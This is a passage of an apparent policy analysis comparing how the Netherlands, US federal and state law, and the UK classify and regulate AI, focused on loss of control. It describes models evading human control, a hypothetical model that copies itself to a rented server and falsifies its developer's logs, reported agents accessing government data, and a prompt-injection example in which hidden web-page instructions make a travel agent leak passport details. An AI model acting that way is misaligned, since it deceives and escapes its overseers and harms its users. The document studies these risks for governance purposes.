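According to Nicolaï, the drafters acknowledge in their explanatory notes that AI increasingly affects national security and that the services have traditionally concentrated on people and organisations. They still put people and organisations at the centre of the definition. This is better evidence for the power of classification than anything in the WRR's report, because the drafters kept the old category even though they had noticed AI's growing effect on security.

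There may be a good reason to keep the law that limits the AIVD to investigating suspicious people and organisations. A secret service has intrusive powers, and this limit protects everyone else from them. If the AIVD could investigate any dangerous technology, it might claim a right to watch every laboratory. A civilian regulator would be better suited to supervise AI companies.

Nicolaï's first question was which Dutch and European bodies may detect, investigate, limit and immediately end a threat from an autonomous system, and under which laws. Part of the answer is the Commission, which can investigate models on the EU market, but its requests and fines would be a slow way to stop an agent already inside a Dutch network.

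### The cabinet vision of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, the cabinet of Prime Minister Rob Jetten published its general AI policy, the *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It begins with AI's potential to change society, the economy, the labour market, government and national security. The cabinet argues that the choices the Netherlands makes now will determine its position and how much influence it keeps over AI's development and use. The *Kabinetsreactie op het SER-advies over werk en AI* (2026), a reply to an advisory council's advice on work and AI published the same day, called AI a building block of the new economy.

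These texts often discuss control, but they usually mean the country's control over its own future. The Dutch government's *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026), also from 6 November, responds to two publications that urged the Netherlands and Europe to keep the *regie* (direction, as in directing a film). In September, the Dutch government's *Reactie op de initiatiefnota 'Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI'* (2026) had spoken of keeping a grip on AI's impact. A country could succeed at all this and still lose control of an AI system. If a Dutch company trained a model on Dutch chips in a Dutch data centre, the Netherlands would not depend on other countries for it, but the model could fail to follow its instructions just as easily as a foreign one.

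The 28-page vision contains only one funding figure, €120 million for Dutch participation in a European AI project (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*). The cabinet had already set this money aside in September. According to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026), it will become available in 2027 and should help develop new technology and infrastructure. The cabinet wants more structural investment in infrastructure, talent and research but gives no amounts. Laurens Dassen, who leads the opposition party Volt, called the vision "a toothless tiger".

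The cabinet's plans for Dutch computing power had no budget, and neither did a safety institute, because the cabinet had not yet decided whether to create one. Funding therefore did not divide neatly between infrastructure and safety.

Put to the five questions, the vision gives these answers.

| Question | Answer in the cabinet vision |
|---|---|
| What is AI? | A technology that will change the economy, the state and national security |
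| Who holds the duty? | Mostly the government itself; companies have duties under EU law |
| What triggers it? | Dates in the government's own planning, such as early 2027 for its computing plans |
| Which harms count? | Dependence on foreign companies, cyberattacks, disinformation and uses that society finds unacceptable |
| Which instrument applies? | Investment, partnerships, public consultation and the AI Act |

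To reduce dependence, the cabinet wants to work with other EU countries and with Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. It also counts on ASML, the chip-machine maker, which the cabinet calls a "unique asset in the global AI stack". The Netherlands has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips, computing power and AI infrastructure. The cabinet therefore aims for the country to have enough to offer that others cannot easily cut it off, which fits the view in the strategy that full independence is out of reach.

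Neither Gore-Langton nor IO+ reports a measure in the vision against systems that escape their developers' control. An infrastructure frame might explain this, but so might the division of work within the EU. The AI Act already covers loss of control, so a Dutch minister who says little about it may regard it as the EU's job. The Dutch case cannot separate these explanations, because Dutch AI policy has emphasised infrastructure in the same years that the EU took over product safety.

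The possible safety institute is the main exception. Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026) reported on 17 September that the prime minister wanted one, as other European countries have. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reported that he also planned talks with like-minded countries about stricter international rules. These steps followed growing public concern about AI's security risks. The government still called AI a system technology, so attention to a danger can evidently grow without a new classification.

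By November the cabinet was still exploring the idea. Gore-Langton writes that the cabinet was considering Britain's AI Security Institute as a model, while IO+ describes the purpose as dealing with emerging risks such as cyberattacks and disinformation. An institute that tests advanced models, as the British one does, could discover that a model evades oversight, whereas one that studied only hackers and disinformation would look for the people behind an attack, as the security services did in 2024.

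An advisory report on the institute was due in December 2026, and the plans for computing power in the first quarter of 2027. Soon after the vision appeared, NPO Radio 1's *We zitten aan het Amerikaanse AI-infuus* described the Jetten cabinet as close to collapse, so another cabinet may have to decide on both.

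## US federal policy: from dangerous capabilities to infrastructure

The US has no higher government to cover risks that federal policy omits, whereas Dutch ministers can leave much of AI safety to the EU. In October 2023 President Joe Biden named the evasion of human control as a danger and ordered AI developers to report to the government. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan of that July treats AI mainly as something the country must build faster than its rivals. Since June 2026 his administration has again paid attention to what the most capable models can do, but its new order focuses on hacking, and participation is voluntary for developers.

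### The order of October 2023

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) dealt with subjects as different as housing discrimination and labels for AI-generated images. Its strictest rules concerned the "dual-use foundation model". The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the order, such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

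- making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or hiding what is happening

The last example comes close to active loss of control, although "permitting" could describe either a model that deceives its developers or one that helps a person deceive them. Elsewhere the order used an existing legal definition of AI as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives", which does not cover goals that nobody set. Biden's officials therefore named a danger associated with the agent framing without classifying AI as an agent.

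A model counted as dual-use even if its developer sold it with safeguards. In notes published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre explained that users can often remove such safeguards with a few hundred dollars of additional training.

No statute gave the president specific authority over AI safety, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from every company developing or planning to develop a dual-use model. The reports had to cover the company's training plans, who held the model's parameters, how the company protected them, and the results of safety tests. Until the government had written guidance on testing, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run for self-replication.

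These duties began much earlier in a model's development than those in the EU's AI Act, most of which apply only once a model reaches the market. The American order required companies to report training they had only planned, even if they would never release the model.

The order used computing power as a provisional test of which models to report. The threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. But according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26, so the order would not have covered them unless the Commerce Department had lowered the threshold.

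The reporting rules also gave officials no power to stop a dangerous model. The order entitled the government to information about loss of control but did not require anyone to prevent it. A company that had never tested its model for self-replication had no results to report, which gave it a reason not to test.

### Revocation and the race

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He could end the order's reporting duties alone because Congress had never written them into a statute, whereas the EU's duties can't be revoked that way.

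Three days later Trump asked for a plan to keep the country dominant in AI. The resulting *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and compares this to the space race. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In Entman's terms, the problem is falling behind, a large part of the cause is regulation, and the remedy is to innovate, build and export. The moral judgement is that American leadership is good for Americans and their allies.

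Calling AI development a race does not classify AI, since countries can race to build products, weapons or power stations. The Plan combines the race frame with the infrastructure frame, and infrastructure is one of its three "pillars", alongside innovation and international diplomacy and security. Like the Dutch WRR, the White House compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies. The WRR concluded that society would have to adapt to AI in many ways, whereas this part of the Plan draws the narrower conclusion that AI needs chip factories, data centres and electricity. The version in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy, attaches these instruments to the main goals:

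| Goal | Instruments |
|---|---|
| More data centres | Exemptions from environmental reviews, faster permits, federal land |
| More electricity | Keeping existing power stations open, quicker grid connections, changes to power markets |
| More American chips | Subsidies without unrelated policy conditions |
| Enough skilled workers | Apprenticeships and training for electricians and other trades |
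| Secure infrastructure | Keeping out adversaries' technology, standards for high-security data centres, shared warnings about threats |
| A lasting lead over rivals | Export controls, checks on where advanced chips are, exports of American AI to allies |

Nearly all of these are tasks for federal agencies, but the Plan proposes a binding requirement in one area related to AI safety. Research institutions that receive federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and this would be enforced instead of left to voluntary promises. The White House was therefore willing to impose a duty to stop people from misusing AI to make a pathogen, but the duty would fall on laboratories, not AI developers.

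Opposition to regulation probably came before the infrastructure frame and led to the loss of the 2023 duties. Trump revoked them six months before the Plan appeared, and the Plan's stated objection is that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Biden's order had also treated computing clusters as a matter of national security while still addressing concerns about human control. Describing AI as something to build suited a government that had already decided not to restrain developers.

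### Interpretability, control and evaluation

The Plan does discuss problems that matter for misalignment. It acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the systems' behaviour hard to predict, so they are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The Plan thus justifies studying the problem by the government's wish to use AI more, although the research could also help people keep control of AI.

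The White House recommended three steps:

1. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, should lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control systems and robustness against attack.
2. The next national research plan should give priority to the same subjects.
3. Several agencies and universities should organise a hackathon to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

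The Plan asks for guidelines to help agencies evaluate the AI systems they use, at least two meetings a year to share evaluation methods, and investment in places to try out AI safely. It also suggests that regulators explore, over time, how evaluations could help them apply existing law. In a separate passage, the Plan calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers. That passage lists cyberattacks, weapons and new security vulnerabilities, but not loss of control.

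None of this requires a developer to understand its model, test it or withhold it if it fails testing. The introduction contains a promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks", which could include loss of control, but it does not assign the task to an agency.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* is more favourable and places investment in interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of the Plan. That overstates its importance, since the subject has one of the Plan's thirty headings and no budget. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was also enthusiastic, particularly about the tests of frontier models, but cautioned in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the Plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

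### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Much of that work fell to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had just changed its name from the US AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change in June 2025, a few months after Britain had dropped "Safety" from the name of its own institute. CAISI remains part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

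In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would instead be the industry's main contact in government. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American systems with those of adversaries, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

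Carvao (2025) said the new name signalled a shift from reducing long-term risks to putting innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". CAISI's list of tasks partly supports this, but the agency still tests models for help with biological weapons, so it has not given up on safety. The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the name. Loss of control is hard to demonstrate until it has happened, so an official could put off testing for it indefinitely. That excuse is weaker after the incidents of 2026, in which models under test got into outside organisations' systems. CAISI could add loss of control without a new mandate, because the words "such as" make the listed risks examples rather than a complete list.

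The statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI systems, alongside backdoors and foreign influence. An American model could also behave covertly, without any foreign government planning it.

### Agents that act on someone's behalf

CAISI began to address agents directly in January 2026, when it asked developers and security researchers for advice. The notice, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent as at least one generative model with software that gives it tools and lets it act at its own discretion, and divides the new risks into three groups.

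Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. For instance, an AI agent booking a family's trip might read a hotel web page containing invisible instructions to send the family's passport details to a stranger. Someone might also have built a backdoor into the model that makes it misbehave when it receives a secret signal. A model that nobody has tampered with may still exploit loopholes in its instructions or "pursue misaligned objectives".

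The goal sense of "agent" therefore has only a small place in American policy. The notice's summary mentions hijacking and backdoors but not misaligned objectives, which are also absent from its detailed questions. The notice also counts misalignment only if it threatens the confidentiality, availability or integrity of computer systems. An agent that booked the family into an expensive hotel because its training had rewarded high sales would harm them without threatening any of those things.

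Companies had commercial reasons to care about the other risks. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

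In February 2026, while responses were still arriving, CAISI launched a programme to develop standards for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes its aim as agents that people adopt with confidence, that work with one another and that act securely for their users. The programme supports voluntary industry standards and openly developed protocols. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), its research concerns security and how an agent proves its identity. A related paper asked for comments on how to authorise an agent to act. Neither NIST description mentions unintended goals.

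CAISI thus pays far more attention to the delegate sense of "agent". If an agent bought non-refundable tickets to the wrong city, good identity records would show which agent bought them and for whom, but not whether it was trying to do what the family wanted.

Still, some measures work regardless of why an agent causes harm. The January notice cites the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. An AI travel agent without access to passport details can't send them to a stranger, whether an attacker told it to or it was pursuing a goal of its own. The notice also includes questions about how to undo an agent's unwanted actions and how people should approve important ones. The resulting standards could reduce the risk of losing control of agents, but companies won't have to follow them.

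### Dangerous capabilities return

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that again singled out the most capable models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instructs agencies to create secret tests for hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

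Developers do not have to take part, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The administration completed the details in August but did not publish them (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated the order as a major change. The Congressional Research Service found some of the order's tasks similar to those in Biden's order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accused the administration of discovering "the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*.

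| Question | October 2023 order | July 2025 Action Plan | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is AI? | For the strictest rules, a model with dangerous capabilities | A technology to build before rivals do | For the new tests, a model with advanced hacking skills |
| Who holds the duty? | Developers and owners of large clusters | Federal agencies | Federal agencies; developers may volunteer |
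| What triggers it? | Developing a model, or intending to | Nothing, for developers | The NSA's designation, then a planned release |
| Which harms count? | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control, and many social harms | Falling behind, dependence on adversaries, misuse | Cyberattacks and theft of technology |
| Which instrument applies? | Mandatory reports | Permits, subsidies, export controls, research | Voluntary testing, cyber defence, prosecution |

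Officials are therefore classifying models by their capabilities again, but evasion of human control has not returned to the list. The new tests may still catch some models that could evade control, since a model would probably need hacking skills to escape from a secure laboratory. But the tests measure only whether a model can break into a system, and a developer worried about losing control also needs to know whether it would do so without being asked.

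The order's section on crime has a similar limit. It tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including through agents, which assumes that someone meant to break in. Nextgov, which published *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), also reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the financial markets regulator. If nobody had told the agents to do this, a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone who meant to break in.

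The June order still frames AI as a race, promising "global AI dominance" and attacking burdensome regulation. As in the EU after ChatGPT, the US government began to pay attention to a danger without first changing how it described AI.

### The administration's case

The administration argues that the United States leads because of light regulation. The Action Plan quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that onerous rules would unfairly favour established companies and paralyse a promising technology. Trump has made a similar complaint about state laws, several of which impose duties on frontier developers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) defends his December 2025 order on state laws as protection from inconsistent and costly rules.

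Vance's point about established companies is partly valid as an objection to detailed product rules, because a start-up may not be able to afford to comply with them. It is a poor objection to the 2023 reporting duties, because hardly any start-up can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

The Plan also argues from safety that because American companies are ahead, the dangers in their models today will probably soon be present in the models of foreign adversaries. A country in the lead can study those dangers and prepare its defences first. The June order applies this by giving hospitals, banks and utilities early access to powerful models so they can protect themselves. The argument is persuasive for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not for loss of control, because the leading country faces that danger first and has nobody else's experience to learn from.

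Cooperation may also have an advantage over Biden's reporting rules, which demanded documents, because the June framework offers access to the model itself. If the developer agrees, an NSA analyst with a month to examine a model could learn more than one who reads the developer's report.

### "Super Intelligence" and the bill to ban it

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that changes what the federal government calls AI but gives developers no new duties. Agencies are to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Safety researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, which they fear nobody could control. The order uses the word approvingly for AI in general.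 Langer and colleagues found that people already expect "artificial intelligence" to be harder to control than a "computer program", so the new name might make the public more nervous.

The same day, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed more data centres that day (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). The government still supports infrastructure while leaving safety mainly to the companies.

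Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. A ban on building a model could apply before any sale, so it could cover models that developers never release. By contrast, the June order lets developers choose whether to tell the government about such models.

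## US courts and states: product defects and catastrophic risk

Federal policy leaves AI developers largely free to decide what they tell the government, but other American laws bind them. People injured by an AI system can sue its maker under product liability law. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws that require developers of the largest models to plan for catastrophes and report dangerous incidents. These state laws can apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used, whereas a product liability claim requires that someone has been injured.

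### Defect, warning and causation

Product liability is mostly state law, much of it made by judges. Suppose a space heater sets fire to a curtain. The heater's owner could argue that it had a design defect because it lacked an automatic shutoff for overheating. Under strict liability, the owner must prove that the heater was defective and that the defect caused the fire, but not that the maker was careless. The owner could also argue that the maker had a duty to warn buyers to keep the heater away from curtains. That claim also requires proof of causation, so in Florida it fails if the owner never read the label, because a better warning would not have prevented the fire.

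Product liability rules apply only to products, and American courts disagree about how far software counts as one. They generally do not treat ideas or words as products. If a reader copies a crime from a novel, for example, the victim cannot sue the publisher for a product defect. Chatbots are a hard case because they affect their users almost entirely through words.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

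Sewell Setzer died by suicide at fourteen in February 2024, after ten months of using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, which asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued, among other things, that the chatbot is software and not a tangible good. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the ruling does not establish that the app was defective or caused Setzer's death.

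Conway held that the app is a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about its design, but not her claims about ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, did not let them exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which the Lyft app had allegedly distracted a driver, who then hit someone. The claim in that case was about the app itself, not any message in it.

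The line between design and expression is hard to draw for a language model. Users encounter a chatbot's stutter only as text, yet Conway treated such mannerisms as a matter of design. If training leaves a chatbot with a tendency to agree with whatever a desperate teenager proposes, lawyers could dispute whether this is a defect in the model or an idea expressed in the conversation. A court that considered it a defect could award damages for misalignment without deciding whether the model had any goal. The line should be easier to draw for agents that buy things or delete files, because a mistaken purchase or deletion doesn't express an idea.

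The defendants mainly objected that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars such claims. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* supports them with a "mountain" of precedent in which courts dismissed claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. Conway answered that the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that such words are speech, which left the question open. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory". The criticism has some force, because people can learn from a sentence regardless of who or what wrote it. But the First Amendment objection is weaker against a claim about missing age checks, which does not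 depend on what the chatbot said.

Conway also let claims against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and supplied the specialised chips and cloud services it needed. If true, this could make Google liable as a component maker. Product law can therefore apply to a company that officials might otherwise regard as an infrastructure provider, at least when it is closely involved in the product. Selling routine cloud services would probably not be enough.

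In January 2026, before any jury had heard the case, Garcia and the defendants told the court they had agreed to settle. The order therefore remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which other courts do not have to follow.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people, as well as federal and state attorneys general, sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Claimants would still have to show that the developer's failure caused harm.

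### Harms that a lawsuit cannot reach

Product liability works well for a case like Garcia's, which has an identifiable victim, a known product and a family able to sue. The threat of a lawsuit can also make companies more careful before anyone is hurt. Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that plaintiffs' lawyers may "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", or that early wins like this one may turn out to be false hope.

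However, nobody can claim compensation for a near miss. If a chatbot encourages a child to self-harm and a parent notices in time, there may be no injury to sue over, even though the same model is talking to many other children. Harm to everyone is also difficult to sue over, because its source is hard to prove. If AI-written falsehoods left every voter slightly worse informed, no voter could show how much of the damage came from one company's model.

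A company with $10 billion can pay at most $10 billion in damages, whether it causes a $10 billion disaster or a $10 trillion one. The threat of damages therefore gives it no further reason to be careful once the possible harm exceeds what it can pay. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, there might be no working court to hear a case, or nobody left to bring one.

### Catastrophic risk in California

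Most states have not concentrated on disasters of this scale. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports of 18 state AI committees and found that they emphasised benefits over risks and usually discussed risks only briefly. California took more interest in catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the later SB 53, in 2024 and then convened a working group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection (AI Safety Newsletter, *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*). SB 53, in force since January 2026, is based on that advice.

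The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

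- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

California's lawmakers describe the model as something that acts, and compare its conduct to human crimes. Unlike the federal definition of AI, theirs includes systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", which could include goals that nobody chose. But the law places every duty on the developer, so the lawmakers did not have to decide whether an AI system can be responsible for anything.

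Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's parameters, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

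If nobody has been harmed, a developer has to report an incident only if the model used deception. For example, a model might copy itself to a rented server and run there for a week without hurting anyone. The developer would probably have to report this if the model had falsified the developer's logs to escape notice, but probably not if nobody was checking the logs and the model left without deceiving anyone.

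Deception also doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The exception makes sense because a company that had to report every such result would have a reason to stop testing.

In California, every developer above the computing threshold must publish basic information about a model when releasing it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it. The framework must cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that one of them circumvents oversight. These large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. California therefore has clear rules for some internally used models that the EU's AI Act may not cover.

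Each company decides how much risk to accept, as under the EU's Code of Practice. The state can fine a company for breaking its own rules but not for writing lax ones. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the law would also have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident. The final law does not require this.

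The computing threshold may be a bigger weakness, since most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. If one of those models deceived Anthropic, California would encourage a report but not require it. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update the definition.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template. The table's New York entries follow the amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Its reporting times and fines for Illinois follow the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

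| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Main dates | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
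| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's rule was broader before it was amended. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the earlier version, which required developers to report any event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls. A first violation could cost up to $10 million. That version would probably have covered the model that moved to a rented server.

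*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor negotiated the amendment with lawmakers. Both versions regulate frontier models, so political bargaining rather than a new classification left a risk uncovered. However, the amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules.

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In the Senate's version, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must be able to see unredacted documents. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a lax framework could pass.

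The five questions bring out how differently product liability and the frontier laws work.

| Question | Product liability | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| What is AI? | A product, where the claim concerns its design | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who holds the duty? | The maker, sometimes a component supplier | The developer, with more duties for large companies |
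| What triggers it? | An injury that a defect or missing warning caused | Training, release, internal use or an incident |
| Which harms count? | Mainly injury to identifiable people and their property | Mass casualties or very costly damage, including from a model that evades control |
| Which instrument applies? | Damages | Published frameworks, incident reports, fines and, in Illinois, audits |

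Neither approach helps the family whose AI system bought tickets to the wrong city. The family's loss is far too small for the frontier laws to apply, and American product liability, like the EU's directive, usually excludes purely financial losses.

The main objection to the frontier laws, which Levi and colleagues raise, is that companies will face a patchwork of state rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, and adds that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. This argument is convincing for these laws, since a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, and imminent dangers within 24, meets the deadlines in all three states. The objection still applies to state AI laws on other subjects, which may differ much more.

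### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override state law, which is called pre-emption. Congress had passed no law that did this for AI by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The main attempts had come from the executive branch. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

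Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, argues that the administration lacks the power to override state laws in this way. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled, so the case did not test his argument. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

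In Congress, the leading proposal comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a safety group thought their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would preserve laws that apply generally, which probably include product liability. In that form, it could weaken state rules on models that evade control while leaving intact the lawsuits that can be brought only after someone is injured.

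On 19 November Trahan called instead for a federal "floor", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which should help this proposal. Applying it would require deciding which laws are more protective, and that could be difficult if, for example, a state required annual audits and the federal law required faster incident reports.

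## The United Kingdom: safety, growth and human control, 2023 to 2026

No part of Britain has its own frontier AI law, as California and New York do, and having left the EU, Britain does not have to adopt the AI Act. If ministers in London leave a risk out of AI policy, another legislature is unlikely to cover it. From 2023 to 2026 ministers treated AI first as a set of uses that existing regulators could supervise, then as infrastructure to build, and finally as agents that might act against instructions. A public research institute studied loss of control throughout this period, but in early December 2026 British law still did not require AI developers to prevent it.

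### Regulating uses and testing models

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It planned no new regulator and, for the time being, no new law. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and banks, would apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. The government argued that a chatbot sorting customers' requests for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. *Refreshing the UK’s strategic approach to AI* (2024), a brief from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, describes Britain's position on regulation as broadly unchanged since 2021.

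This approach has the same weakness as the EU's high-risk rules. If a model tends to deceive people, it may do so in the clothes shop as well as the hospital, but no regulator is responsible for the model itself. The white paper's definition of AI could have led the government to a different approach, because the two features it picked out, adaptivity and autonomy, come close to describing an agent. Officials noted that autonomy can make it hard to say who is responsible for an outcome, but the government still divided oversight among regulators according to where people use AI.

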